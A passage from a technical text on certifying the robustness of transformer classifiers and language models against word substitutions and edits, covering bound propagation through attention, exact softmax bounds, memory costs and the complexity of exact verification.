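where $e_{i,w}$ is the embedding of wording $w$ at position $i$. This takes one dot product for each word on each list, so 50 for the ten-word example and 100 for the twenty-word version. The result is exactly the minimum over the lists, with no box or ball around them. It also equals the minimum over the hulls, because a linear function on a hull is always smallest at one of the corners. The difficulty of constructing a hull therefore does not matter at this step.

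Often the property allows at most $k$ changed words. Xu and colleagues use dynamic programming to minimize linear bounds over synonym substitutions. In such a scheme, let $u_i$ be the term for the original word at position $i$ and $r_i$ the smallest term among its alternatives. If $D(i,j)$ is the smallest sum over the first $i$ positions with exactly $j$ words changed, then

$$D(i,j)=\min\big\{\,D(i-1,j)+u_i,\;\; D(i-1,j-1)+r_i\,\big\}.$$

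The answer is $c$ plus the smallest of $D(n,0),\dots,D(n,k)$ for $n$ positions. Beyond the dot products, this takes about $nk$ steps.

Take four positions, $k=2$ and $c=-0.3$, with the following terms.

| Position | Original word | Alternatives | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4, 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.6, −0.2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.1, −0.2 | 0.4 |

With the original words the bound is $1.4-0.3=1.1$. Changing all four words for the worst lowers it by 1.3 to −0.2, so the method cannot certify unlimited changes. With two changes, the worst choice is positions 2 and 4. The recurrence gives $D(4,2)=0.5$, so the bound is 0.2 and the property holds. The 11 dot products cover all 26 prompts with at most two changes. (Because the terms do not interact, one can also sort the drops and subtract the two largest.)

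This minimum is exact for the linear bound, but the bound can lie well below the true margin. Wherever the network applies a nonlinear function or multiplies computed values, the analysis replaces the true function with linear bounds, which depend on the range of values there. Even if each range is computed with at most two words changed, different units can reach their extremes under different changes. One unit might be lowest when words 1 and 2 change, and another when words 3 and 4 change. An analysis that keeps only the two ranges must allow both units to be at their lowest at once, as though four words had changed.

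Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2024), in *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN*, use the example text "A B", in which at most one letter may change to lower case. Storing a separate interval for each position's key allows position 1 to be "A" or "a" and position 2 to be "B" or "b" independently, so it also allows the forbidden text "a b".

### Edits that change the length

So far every edit has replaced one token with another. Deleting the third word of a prompt moves the fourth word to position 3, and so on. If the deletion may happen anywhere, each position's region must include the words that could shift into it, which are unrelated to each other. The inputs also no longer have the same number of rows, and a box requires a fixed number.

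Zhang and colleagues handle the shift by keeping each word's token embedding $t_j$ separate from the position vector $p_i$. Their models add the two to form the input vector, so when the original word $j$ moves to position $i$, they use $t_j+p_i$. For example, deleting "to" from "to the" moves "the" to the first position, which changes its vector from $t_2+p_2$ to $t_2+p_1$.

An earlier method for LSTMs groups together all edited texts that have reached the same point with the same edits used up, and keeps one enclosure per group. That works because an LSTM reads text word by word and its next state depends only on the current word and the previous state. Attention looks back at all earlier positions, so Zhang and colleagues rewrite it as a running calculation. Write $s_i$ for the attention score of the last position on position $i$, $v_i$ for the value and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Starting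 from $g_1=s_1$ and $f_1=v_1$, they compute

$$f_i=v_i\,\sigma(s_i-g_{i-1})+f_{i-1}\,\sigma(g_{i-1}-s_i),\qquad g_i=\log\!\big(e^{g_{i-1}}+e^{s_i}\big).$$

Here $g_i$ is the logarithm of the softmax denominator so far, and $f_i$ is the weighted average so far. After the last token, $f_n$ equals the attention output.

The test model was a sentiment classifier with one attention layer, two heads and no layer normalization. Each sentence could have up to two words duplicated and up to two replaced by synonyms. When the model was trained for certification, the method certified 64.80% of test sentences. Running the model on every variant showed that it classified all of them correctly for 72.71% of test sentences. With ordinary training, the method certified only 9.06%, although the model was right on all variants for 63.32%. The running calculation is slower than ordinary attention because a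 graphics processor can no longer process all positions at once. The equivalence applies to a single layer. In a deeper model, the second layer's keys and values are computed from attention outputs, each with its own query, so two running quantities are no longer enough.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues bound the effect of each edit instead of using a region. They count edits by *Levenshtein distance*, the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another, and compute a number $G$ such that a single edit never changes the margin by more than $G$. If the margin is 2.3 and $G$ is 1, no two edits can change the answer. Their classifier applies convolutions to small windows of neighbouring characters, then sums the results over all positions. An inserted character affects only the few windows that contain it, and shifting the rest of the text does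 not change the sum. $G$ is the product of one factor per layer, and training divides each layer by its factor to keep $G$ at or below 1.

On news items, this certified 38.80% of texts against any one edit and 13.93% against any two, in about a hundredth of a second per text. Testing every possible single edit took 29 seconds and showed that the model withstood them all on 62.07% of texts. Interval bounds took longer than testing every edit and certified only 29.10%, because they still required running the first layers on each edited text. Capping $G$ also lowers accuracy. On film-review sentences, models with the cap scored 63% to 67%, while the same networks without it scored 86% to 89% but had no certified sentences.

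Abad Rocamora and colleagues explain that their certificate does not carry over to transformers because standard attention has no finite $G$ that holds for all inputs, and because a tokenizer can turn one changed character into several changed tokens. For the 200-token prompt in the running example, direct enumeration is better when the number of edits is small. Deleting one token gives at most 200 prompts, which take under two seconds to run at the speed assumed earlier. Deleting two gives at most 19,900, which take under three minutes. Checking every one-token insertion takes about as long as checking every one-token replacement, 2.4 days.

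## Bounding attention and softmax layer by layer

Once a verifier has a linear lower bound on the margin, minimizing it over the word lists takes one dot product per word. Deriving the bound takes nearly all the computation and causes nearly all the loss of tightness, because the verifier has to carry the bound through every operation of every layer.

### From embeddings to attention scores

Linear bound propagation usually works backward from the output. Suppose the verifier knows that the margin is at least $\Lambda h+\Delta$, where $h$ holds the values after some operation. If that operation is an affine map $h=Wg+b$, substituting it gives

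$$m\;\ge\;\Lambda W g+(\Lambda b+\Delta),$$

which is exactly as tight as before. The maps that produce queries, keys and values are of this kind, so they cost computation but no accuracy.

For a function of one number, such as ReLU or the exponential, the verifier substitutes the line below the function where the coefficient in $\Lambda$ is positive and the line above it where the coefficient is negative. To choose these lines, it first finds a range for each value in the earlier layers by treating that value as an output and substituting back from there.

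An attention score is a sum of products of query and key entries, and each product needs planes instead of lines. Let $q$ lie between $\underline q$ and $\overline q$, and $k$ between $\underline k$ and $\overline k$. Neither $q-\underline q$ nor $k-\underline k$ can be negative, so their product is at least zero. Multiplying it out gives a plane below $qk$, and the same argument with $\overline k-k$ gives a plane above it:

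$$\underline k\,q+\underline q\,k-\underline q\,\underline k\;\le\; qk\;\le\;\overline k\,q+\underline q\,k-\underline q\,\overline k .$$

Shi and colleagues use these two planes. An earlier method for recurrent networks found its planes by gradient descent, which would be too slow for the many products in attention. Each formula above takes a few operations.

At the centre of the two ranges, each plane is off by the product of the half-widths. If both factors lie in $[-1,1]$, the true product at the centre is 0, the lower plane gives −1 and the upper plane gives 1. A score in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, adds 64 such products and divides by $\sqrt{64}=8$, so its bounds are off by 8 in each direction. If two scores can each range from −8 to 8, the ratio of their attention weights can be as large as $e^{16}$, nearly nine million, so the bounds barely constrain where the model attends.

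With factors in $[-0.1,0.1]$, each plane is off by 0.01 at the centre and the score by 0.08. The ratio of two weights can then change by at most 17%. Making the ranges ten times narrower reduced the error a hundredfold, which is why certificates exist for small regions but quickly become impossible to obtain as the regions grow.

### From scores to weights

The exponential in softmax curves upward, so any tangent lies below it and the chord between the ends of the range lies above it. The chord's largest error is 0.005 for scores in $[-0.1,0.1]$, 0.56 for scores in $[-1,1]$, and nearly 2,300 for scores in $[-8,8]$.

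Shi and colleagues bound the division by the sum of the exponentials in two steps. They first bound the reciprocal of the sum, which is again a function of one number, and then use the product planes to bound its product with the exponential. Both steps reuse the earlier methods, but the resulting bounds only partly account for the fact that each exponential is also a term in the sum.

Take three keys whose scores all lie in $[-1,1]$. An exponential can be as large as $e\approx 2.72$, and the sum as small as $3/e\approx 1.10$. Dividing one range by the other allows a weight of 2.46, although no weight can exceed 1. The largest possible weight occurs when one score is at the top of its range and the other two are at the bottom:

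$$\frac{e}{e+2e^{-1}}\approx 0.787 .$$

The smallest is 0.063, by the same reasoning in reverse. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) gives these exact limits for any number of keys.

Even with exact limits on each weight, a verifier can overestimate the output if it treats the weights as independent. Suppose the three keys have the values 0, 1 and 2. The output is a weighted average of these values, so it can never exceed 2, but a verifier that lets each weight reach 0.787 independently gets an upper bound of $0.787\times(0+1+2)=2.36$. Also requiring the weights to sum to 1 lowers this bound to 1.72.

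### The exact optimum over a box of scores

Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, solve this step exactly. They assume that the verifier has a range for each score and a fixed value $c_j$ for each key, and they compute the true extremes of the weighted average

$$F(s)=\frac{\sum_j c_j e^{s_j}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

over all scores in those ranges.

Raising one score while the others stay fixed always moves the average toward that key's value. An optimum therefore lies at a corner of the box of scores, where every score is at one end of its range. With $K$ keys there are $2^K$ corners, too many to try for a long text. But at the maximum, every key whose value is above the average has its highest score, and every key whose value is below the average has its lowest. Once the keys are sorted by value, only the cutoff between the two groups is unknown, which leaves $K+1$ candidates.

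For the three keys above there are four.

| Keys with their highest score | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| The key with value 2 | 1.68 |
| The keys with values 2 and 1 | 1.40 |
| All three | 1.00 |

The exact maximum is 1.68, compared with bounds of 1.72 and 2.36 from the ranges of the weights. For 128 keys, the method checks 129 candidates instead of about $3\times10^{38}$ corners, and most of the computation is sorting. No sound method that uses only the score ranges and the fixed values can give a tighter bound, because some choice of scores within those ranges attains this maximum.

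Exact optimization helped on randomly generated attention heads with an input radius of 0.02, but not enough for large heads. The table compares it with an earlier method that encloses softmax between convex and concave functions. Each row covers 600 trials. The last column gives the average margin under the strongest attack that Rezazadeh and Davoodi found.

| Keys | Certified, earlier method | Certified, exact softmax | Mean lower bound, exact softmax | Mean margin under attack |
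|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.8% | 18.0% | −0.20 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 2.3% | 5.3% | −0.34 | 0.16 |
| 16 | 0% | 0.7% | −0.43 | 0.09 |
| 32 | 0% | 0% | −0.47 | 0.07 |
| 128 | 0% | 0% | −0.53 | 0.01 |

The bounds loosen only slightly as the number of keys grows, with the distance between the last two columns rising from 0.46 to 0.54. The margins shrink much more, probably because averaging more random values makes the classes harder to tell apart. The score ranges in these trials came from plain interval arithmetic, which is looser than linear bounds.

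Trained models did much better. For a one-layer model that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones and divides each image into 49 patches, the exact method raised the certified share at a pixel radius of 0.03 from 46.5% with CROWN, a standard linear bound propagation method, to 92.5%. The gains were smaller when a residual sum and a feed-forward part followed the attention layer. On pictures of clothing at radius 0.02, certified accuracy rose from 5.6% to 14.0% for a model that correctly classified 70.8% of the unmodified images.

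In a similar model for handwritten digits, the exact softmax step took 0.02% of the running time. Computing the ranges and values that go into it took about a second per image, roughly ten times as long as running CROWN alone.

The remaining looseness arises because the box of scores leaves out how the scores vary together. Softmax does not change if every score rises by the same amount. If the three scores above always move together, the output is exactly 1, but the box still allows anything from 0.32 to 1.68.

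The box also treats a key's score and value as unrelated. Suppose one key has score 0 and value 0, and another has score $t$ and value $1-t$, with $t$ between −1 and 1. The second key's value is highest when its attention weight is lowest, and the output never exceeds 0.57. Bounding the score and the value separately combines the highest weight, 0.73, with the highest value, 2, and gives 1.46. The bound also loosens because the method optimizes each position of the text separately, although a single input may not be the worst case for all of them.

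### Values, normalization and the feed-forward part

If the values vary as well, each product of weight and value needs its own pair of planes, each off at the centre by the product of the two half-widths. Ataei shows that the widths of all the weight ranges add up to at most $2\sinh w$, where $w$ is the width of the widest score range, regardless of the number of keys, so a longer text need not make this step worse. For score ranges of width 0.2, this bound is about 0.4, so the total error at the centre is at most about 0.2 times the largest half-width of a value.

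In the normalization step, bounding each squared entry separately gives too loose a bound when the entries cannot all be large at once. If the point $(\delta_1, \delta_2)$ lies in a disc of radius 1, the sum of the two squares is at most 1, but bounding each square by 1 and adding gives 2. For GPT-2 small, whose vectors have 768 entries, Ataei finds that a coordinate-by-coordinate method overestimates the quadratic part of the change in the variance by a factor of 767 when the changes lie within a ball.

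The same calculation for RMSNorm with the running example's 4,096 entries gives a factor of 4,096. The squares would have no such loss if the values filled a box, because all the entries could then reach their limits together, but the values that reach the second layer no longer fill one.

Some verification studies avoid the problem by changing the model. Liu and colleagues trained their standard test models with a normalization that leaves out the variance. A certificate for such a model does not apply to an ordinary model with the same number of layers.

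The only nonlinear function in an older feed-forward part is ReLU, which needs no approximation if its input range lies entirely above or entirely below zero. If the range crosses zero, the upper bound is the chord, and the lower bound can be any line $\alpha x$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The gated version in Ministral 3 adds 14,336 products at every position, and each product needs planes to bound it.

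### Zonotopes and Lipschitz constants

A *zonotope* offers another way to keep track of how values depend on each other. It writes each value as a centre plus a weighted sum of shared unknowns:

$$x=c+\sum_i a_i\varepsilon_i,\qquad y=d+\sum_i b_i\varepsilon_i,\qquad \varepsilon_i\in[-1,1].$$

Adding and subtracting values is exact, and any unknown that appears in both can cancel. Multiplying $x$ by $y$ produces terms such as $\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_2$, which do not fit the form. The simplest remedy is to collect these terms into one new unknown with coefficient $\left(\sum_i|a_i|\right)\left(\sum_i|b_i|\right)$. This coefficient is the product of the two half-widths, which equals the error of the planes at the centre. A verifier propagates zonotopes forward through the network in a single pass, without the repeated backward substitution, but every nonlinear operation adds an unknown. Practical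 tools merge some unknowns to save memory, which makes the bounds looser. Liu and colleagues cite a 2021 verifier for transformers that uses an extended form of zonotope.

A *Lipschitz constant* is much simpler still. It limits how fast a function's output can change compared with its input. Ataei proves that if the scores change from $s$ to $s'$, the weights change by at most

$$\|\mathrm{softmax}(s)-\mathrm{softmax}(s')\|_1\;\le\;\tfrac12\Big(\max_j(s_j-s'_j)-\min_j(s_j-s'_j)\Big),$$

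where the left side adds up the absolute changes in all the weights. The constant $\tfrac12$ does not depend on the number of keys and cannot be lowered. In the example with three keys, moving from equal scores to anywhere in the box changes the weights by at most 1 in total. That limits the output to 2, which was already obvious from the values.

Constants for successive layers multiply, so if one layer can enlarge a change by a factor of up to $L_1$ and the next by up to $L_2$, the bound for the two together is $L_1L_2$. The residual sum adds the original change to the layer's output, so even if attention and the feed-forward part together halve every change, the constant for the whole layer is 1.5. Over 34 layers that comes to about 970,000. The real network is usually far less sensitive, because the change that one layer amplifies most is rarely the one the next layer does, but multiplying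 constants doesn't account for this. Attention also multiplies queries by keys, so it has a finite constant only within a bounded region.

### Counting operations and memory

GPT-2 small has 12 attention heads per layer, and each query or key has 64 entries. For 128 tokens without the causal mask, computing the scores takes

$$12\times128\times128\times64\approx 12.6\ \text{million}$$

scalar products per layer. Multiplying weights by values takes the same number again, for a total of about 25 million, each with its own planes. The causal mask would roughly halve this. For the running example, with its 200 tokens and the mask, the count is about 165 million per layer and 5.6 billion over 34 layers.

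The planes take little time to compute, but each one joins two linear functions, and storing those functions can take a lot of memory. In a fully backward method, each value depends on all $n$ positions once the substitution has passed through attention. Shi and colleagues avoid this by computing the bounds for attention in a forward pass, as linear functions of the changed embeddings, and using the slower but tighter backward pass for the other operations. This reduces the computation in the backward pass by a factor proportional to $n$ and keeps the bounds about as tight.

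If one word varies in GPT-2 small, a linear function of its embedding has 768 coefficients. One layer's output contains $128\times768=98{,}304$ values, each with a lower and an upper function, so storing them takes 151 million numbers, or 0.6 gigabytes at four bytes each. If all 128 words vary, each function has 98,304 coefficients, and the same layer takes 77 gigabytes. There are twice as many attention scores as output values, so their bounds take twice as much memory. The arithmetic is less of an obstacle than the memory, since combining the functions for all 25 million products takes about 20 trillion operations per layer, or about a twentieth of a second at the accelerator speed assumed earlier.

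In the running example, ten varying words with 4,096 coordinates each would require 268 gigabytes of memory for the output of a single layer. If the words come from lists, a verifier can use less memory by expressing its bounds in terms of each wording's weight in the hull instead of the coordinates. Ten lists of five words then need 50 coefficients per function, which reduces the memory to about a third of a gigabyte.

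### Choosing better planes

The lower plane given above is exact when either factor is at the bottom of its range. With both factors in $[-1,1]$, it is off by 4 at the opposite corner. A second lower plane is exact where the first is poor:

$$\overline k\,q+\overline q\,k-\overline q\,\overline k\;\le\;qk .$$

A matching second plane also lies above the product. Taking the tighter of the two at each point would give a better bound than either alone, but that bound would have a fold, and the number of flat pieces would grow exponentially with the number of operations.

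BuFFeT, the method of Liu and colleagues, uses a weighted average of the two planes, which is still a plane and still sound:

$$(1-\alpha)\times\text{first plane}+\alpha\times\text{second plane},\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1 .$$

Liu and colleagues derive this formula by writing the folded bound with a ReLU, so they can choose $\alpha$ with existing methods for setting the slope of a ReLU's lower line. Shi and colleagues' method corresponds to always setting $\alpha=0$. BuFFeT has a rule-based version, which sets each $\alpha$ to 0 or 1 depending on the range of the ReLU's input, and an optimized version, which adjusts all the $\alpha$ values by gradient descent until the lower bound on the margin becomes positive.

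The test models classified the sentiment of film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) and business reviews from Yelp. They had 1, 2, 3 or 6 layers, with 8 attention heads and vectors of 512 numbers. TinyBERT, a compressed language model with 4 layers, served as a more realistic case. Each of the ten trained models had 140 tasks. Each task varied the embedding of one word within a ball and searched for the largest radius that the method could certify. These radii are useful for comparing methods, but they do not by themselves guarantee anything about word swaps, because the ball need not contain any synonyms.

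With one layer, all the methods certified similar radii. With six layers, the rule-based version certified radii up to 1.8 times as large as Shi and colleagues' method, and the optimized version up to 3.6 times as large. On TinyBERT, the largest gain was about 2.7 times. The rule-based version sometimes did worse than Shi and colleagues' method, and the optimized version did so once.

The improvement looks smaller at a fixed radius. On the three-layer SST model, optimizing the planes raised the lower bound on the margin by an average of 0.46% of its size, a tighter softmax bound raised it by 1.18%, and both together by 1.61%.

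The average times per SST task, on two graphics processors, were as follows.

| Layers | Shi and colleagues' method | BuFFeT, rule-based | BuFFeT, optimized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 s | 0.09 s | 5.8 s |
| 2 | 0.17 s | 0.26 s | 14.7 s |
| 3 | 1.05 s | 1.76 s | 102 s |
| 6 | 11.4 s | 12.6 s | 974 s |
| 4 (TinyBERT) | 4.3 s | 5.3 s | 281 s |

Going from one layer to six multiplies the time by 170 to 190 for both the baseline and the optimized version, so the time grows slightly slower than the cube of the depth. If that trend continued to 34 layers, the baseline would take about 35 minutes and the optimized version about two days. The running example's vectors are also eight times as wide, which would multiply these times by a large but predictable factor. Someone with enough hardware could run the whole computation.

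Hardware cannot make up for loose bounds, and bounds can loosen quickly as the input region widens. Rezazadeh and Davoodi report that, on the model for handwritten zeros and ones with 16 patches and a single attention layer, CROWN's average lower bound fell from 1.9 at radius 0.02 to −8.3 at 0.03 and −74.5 at 0.05.

Suppose each layer passes on a half-width $r$ through the residual sum and adds an error of $r^2$ from its products, so the next layer starts from $r+r^2$. Starting from 0.01, the half-width after 34 layers is only 0.015. Starting from 0.1, it exceeds 1 after 12 layers and 1,600 after 15. Real layers have other gains and losses, but products of ranges create the same kind of threshold. Bounds that start below it remain useful through many layers, but wider ones soon become worthless, and running the computer longer does not help.

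### Bounding several operations together

Better planes cannot remove all of this error. At the centre of the ranges, both lower planes are off by the product of the half-widths, so every weighted average of them is off by the same amount. BuFFeT can tilt the bound to make it tighter at the corners that matter, but this does not reduce the error at the centre.

Ataei proves a general version of this limit. Any method that bounds one operation at a time, whatever slopes it uses, adds up the worst second-order error of each operation. In the real network, a single input has to cause all of these errors at once, so the true worst case can be much smaller than the bound. The simplest example is the variance inside the normalization step, with its factor of 767. For a whole transformer layer, how far the bound exceeds the true worst case depends on how many different directions the individual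 errors point in.

The alternative is to bound a whole attention head as one problem. Ataei's *conic relaxation* introduces a variable for every product of two unknowns, including each attention weight times the change in its token. It requires the matrix of these variables to be positive semidefinite, a condition that every genuine set of products satisfies and that solvers can handle efficiently. The relaxation exactly represents the condition that each weight is at least the exponential of its log-weight, and replaces the exponential with a chord only in the reverse inequality. Because the weights and tokens appear in the same problem, the relaxation limits how far a high weight can be combined with a value that does not occur alongside it.

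For small regions, the error of this bound shrinks with the square of the radius, while the error of a bound that uses separate ranges for scores and values shrinks only in proportion to the radius. The head's output also moves in proportion to the radius, so the simpler bound can overestimate that movement by the same percentage however small the region is.

Ataei tested both kinds of bound on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, with every token in the context varying within a ball. The table gives the median gap between each bound and the worst output a search found, as a share of the distance the output can move.

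| Radius, as a share of each token's norm | Conic relaxation | Separate ranges |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 20.5% |
| 0.5% | 4.8% | 23.3% |
| 1% | 13.5% | 32.2% |
| 2% | 21.2% | 34.9% |

The conic bound was also tighter on every head than both CROWN and a version of CROWN with optimized slopes, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. Its advantage over separate ranges is greatest at radii below about 0.4% of a token's norm. At 1%, the score ranges in a typical head allow some attention weight to change by a factor of about 14, and replacing a word usually moves its embedding by much more than 1%. Ataei proves that, if P ≠ NP, no efficient method can be accurate on every head when tokens vary in boxes and the scores can move by a constant amount. The question remains open for tokens that vary in balls, as they do in these tests.

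The relaxation also takes a lot of time and memory. With four processor threads, a single head took a median of 22 seconds for 5 tokens, 115 seconds for 9 and 382 seconds for 13. The side of the matrix grows in proportion to the number of tokens, from 965 for 5 tokens to 2,509 for 13. If all 200 tokens of the running example varied, the side would be 77,000, and the matrix alone would take 47 gigabytes for each of the model's 1,088 heads. Ataei notes that a weaker version, which splits the matrix into one small block per key, would grow only in proportion to the number of keys and keep the quadratic accuracy for small regions. Ataei does not measure how much less tight this version would be.

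## Exact verification, its hardness and its solvers

Enumeration is complete, meaning it always ends with a certificate or a counterexample, but it is far too slow for the twenty-word prompt. Other complete methods check many inputs at once, and complexity theory limits how fast any of them can be in the worst case.

### What the hardness results cover

Exact verification of a feed-forward ReLU network means deciding whether some input within given linear limits produces an output within given linear limits, such as a negative margin. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete. If such an input exists, a list of the ReLUs active on it is a short proof, because fixing the list makes the network linear and linear programming can then find such an input quickly. But $n$ ReLUs allow up to $2^n$ lists, and no known algorithm finds the right one in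 polynomial time for every network.

Word lists do not remove the difficulty. Take a logical formula with variables $b_1,\dots,b_n$, and let $b_i$ be 1 or 0 depending on which of two wordings the prompt has at position $i$. For the clause "$b_1$ or $b_2$ or not $b_3$", the unit

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(b_3-b_1-b_2)$$

equals 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. An attention head with equal weights can collect the bits at the last position, and the feed-forward part can hold one such unit per clause. If the margin is the sum of these units minus ½, it is negative for some prompt exactly when some choice of bits makes every clause true. An efficient complete method for one-layer transformers with two wordings per position would therefore solve the satisfiability problem, the original NP-complete problem.

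A counterexample is easy to check by running the model on both inputs. A proof that no counterexample exists may be much longer than a counterexample. Unless NP equals coNP, which most researchers doubt, no proof system has a short proof for every true property of this kind. These results concern worst-case networks, and a trained model may be easier to verify.

Exponentials raise a different problem, because it is unknown whether any algorithm can verify every network that uses them. For networks with smooth activations such as the sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-x})$, Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) proved in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* that a general verification algorithm exists if and only if some procedure can decide every statement about real numbers built from addition, multiplication and the exponential function. Whether such a procedure exists is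 an open problem posed by the logician Alfred Tarski. With two keys, a softmax weight is exactly a sigmoid of the difference between the two scores, so the same question arises for transformers when embeddings vary over a continuous region. In practice it matters only when the smallest margin is exactly zero. If the margin is positive, dividing the region finely enough eventually proves it, and if it is negative, a fine enough search finds a counterexample.

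The most severe hardness result concerns texts of unlimited length. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024), Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange ask whether a given transformer encoder accepts at least one text. For the idealized encoders that theorists usually study, this question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it for every encoder. It becomes decidable if the encoder stores its numbers in a fixed number of bits, because rounding limits what attention can do over a long text. Even then, some versions of the problem are NEXPTIME-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve them.

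The running example avoids undecidability because its prompts have 200 tokens and its word lists are finite. It does not avoid NP-hardness.

### A single attention head

The results for a single attention head are more encouraging. Ataei considers the largest value the head's output can reach along one direction, such as one that lowers the margin.

| What varies | Finding the exact worst case |
|---|---|
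| The scores, each within its own range, with fixed values | Efficient, by sorting |
| Key tokens in boxes or ellipsoids, with a fixed query | Efficient |
| All tokens, including the query, each from a list | Efficient |
| The query and one key, each in a box | NP-hard |

The hard case comes from the product of query and key. If every coordinate of both tokens can vary between −1 and 1, the highest score occurs at a corner, where each coordinate is either −1 or 1. Finding the best corner can encode the maximum-cut problem of dividing a graph's vertices into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. Two tokens are enough for this encoding, even if their value vectors are fixed.

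Approximating the worst case is also hard in general. Ataei considers heads of this kind whose score varies by between 1.12 and 2 units, enough to change the ratio of two attention weights by a factor of 3 to 7. Unless P = NP, every efficient method must overestimate the worst case on some of these heads by more than 1/200 of the output's full range. An efficient method could still be accurate on most trained heads.

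### Listed substitutions, step by step

With word lists and a fixed query, each candidate word $w$ at position $j$ has one attention score $s_{j,w}$ and one value $h_{j,w}$ along the chosen direction. Let a higher $h$ mean more harm to the margin. The head's output for a particular choice of words is

$$F=\frac{\sum_j e^{s_j}h_j}{\sum_j e^{s_j}} .$$

To ask whether $F$ can exceed some number $\lambda$, multiply both sides by the denominator, which is always positive. The condition becomes

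$$\sum_j e^{s_j}(h_j-\lambda)>0 .$$

Each term now depends on one position only, so the best choice at each position does not depend on the others. The largest possible sum is

$$H(\lambda)=\sum_j\max_w e^{s_{j,w}}(h_{j,w}-\lambda).$$

It falls steadily as $\lambda$ rises, and the exact worst case is the value of $\lambda$ at which it reaches zero.

We can apply this to twenty positions with five wordings each. To keep the arithmetic short, we suppose that every position has the same list, and that the other 180 prompt tokens have a combined exponential weight of 20 and contribute no harm. We start from $\lambda=0$ and choose the wording with the largest term.

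| Wording | $e^{s}$ | Harm $h$ | Term at $\lambda=0$ | Term at $\lambda=0.8$ | Term at $\lambda=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (original) | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.8 | −1 |
| B | 1 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| C | 2 | 1.5 | 3.0 | **1.4** | **1.0** |
| D | 4 | 1.0 | **4.0** | 0.8 | 0 |
| E | 0.5 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

Wording D scores highest, and using it everywhere gives an output of $80/(20+80)=0.8$. At $\lambda=0.8$ wording C scores highest, and using it everywhere gives $60/(20+40)=1$. At $\lambda=1$ wording C still scores highest, and its twenty terms of 1.0 cancel the −20 from the unchanged tokens, so $H(1)=0$ and no combination exceeds 1. The worst case therefore uses wording C throughout, which is neither the most harmful wording, which would give 0.93, nor the one with the most attention.

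The lists allow $5^{20}$ inputs, but the calculation needs only 100 candidate scores and one score for each unchanged token. If the word at the query position is on a list, the method solves the problem once for each of the five candidates for that position and takes the worst result. Each of these five problems has 95 scores for the other listed words and one for the query's own key, for a total of 480. The method also returns the words that attain the worst case. It is easy to limit the number of changed words to $k$, because for a given $\lambda$ one can sort the gains from changing each word and keep the $k$ largest.

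### Why the method stops at one head

A layer of the model in the running example has 32 heads that all read the same words. Solving each head separately may select "large" at position 3 for one head and "huge" there for another, so adding the 32 worst cases gives a bound that is still sound but no longer exact. Multiplying by the denominator works for a single ratio, but with two ratios it creates products between positions, so the terms no longer separate. The feed-forward part is also an obstacle, since the satisfiability construction above needed only one head with equal weights and one layer of ReLUs.

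A second layer also makes the short lists very long. After the first layer, the vector at each position depends on the word there and on all earlier words. The key at the first variable word has five versions, the key at the second has 25, and the key at the twentieth has $5^{20}$. A table of candidates for the second layer would have about $1.2\times10^{14}$ entries for these positions alone. The method also could not choose each key's version independently, because a version of the twentieth key computed with "big" at position 3 is incompatible with a version of the tenth key computed with "large" there. Ignoring such conflicts would again give a relaxation.

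### Mixed-integer programs

A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) is a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. It can represent a ReLU exactly. If the input $x$ lies between $l<0$ and $u>0$, a variable $z$ that must be 0 or 1 records which side of zero it is on:

$$y\ge 0,\qquad y\ge x,\qquad y\le uz,\qquad y\le x-l(1-z).$$

With $z=0$ these force $y=0$, and with $z=1$ they force $y=x$.

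Softmax has no such encoding because its exponentials are curved, but an alternative called *sparsemax* does. Sparsemax subtracts a threshold $\tau$ from every score and sets negative results to zero, with $\tau$ chosen so that the weights sum to 1. For scores of 1, 0.6 and −0.5, the threshold is 0.3 and the weights are 0.7, 0.3 and 0, whereas softmax gives about 0.53, 0.35 and 0.12. Each sparsemax weight is a ReLU of $s_j-\tau$, so one whole-number variable per weight is enough. Ataei cites earlier work that uses mixed-integer programming to find the exact worst case for sparsemax attention.

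The program must still handle the multiplications. If queries, keys and values all vary, it needs quadratic constraints and becomes a mixed-integer quadratically constrained program (MIQCP), which is harder to solve. The program is also large, because with the causal mask the 200-token prompt has 643,200 attention weights per layer across 32 heads. A solver can drop the whole-number variable for any weight that its ranges already show to be zero or positive, but wide ranges leave many undecided. According to Rezazadeh and Davoodi, MILP, MIQCP and the solvers described below can settle small instances but do not scale to dense softmax attention.

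### Branch-and-bound

Branch-and-bound works with any function that a verifier can enclose. It computes a bound for the whole input set, and if that bound doesn't prove the property, it splits the set into smaller cases and bounds each one. Smaller cases have narrower ranges, so their bounds are tighter. For a product of two factors in $[-1,1]$, the planes from the previous section are off by 1 at the centre. Halving one range reduces the error to 0.5, and halving both reduces it to 0.25 but creates four cases.

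Rezazadeh and Davoodi ran a branch-and-bound verifier on small attention blocks for image classification, with a limit of 600 seconds per instance. In representative runs, the verifier took 268 to 395 seconds per trial, while linear bounds with optimized slopes took 1.5 to 3.7 seconds and their own exact softmax step took under a tenth of a second. They counted timeouts, memory failures and internal errors as uncertified. Their method was competitive with or better than the branch-and-bound verifier on these blocks.

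A verifier can split on the words or on values inside the network. Splitting on a word replaces one case with five, one for each wording. This narrows the ranges of every later unit that depends on the word. The splitting must end, because after twenty splits each case is a single prompt, which the verifier can run. At worst, the verifier enumerates every prompt and also spends time on bounds that fail.

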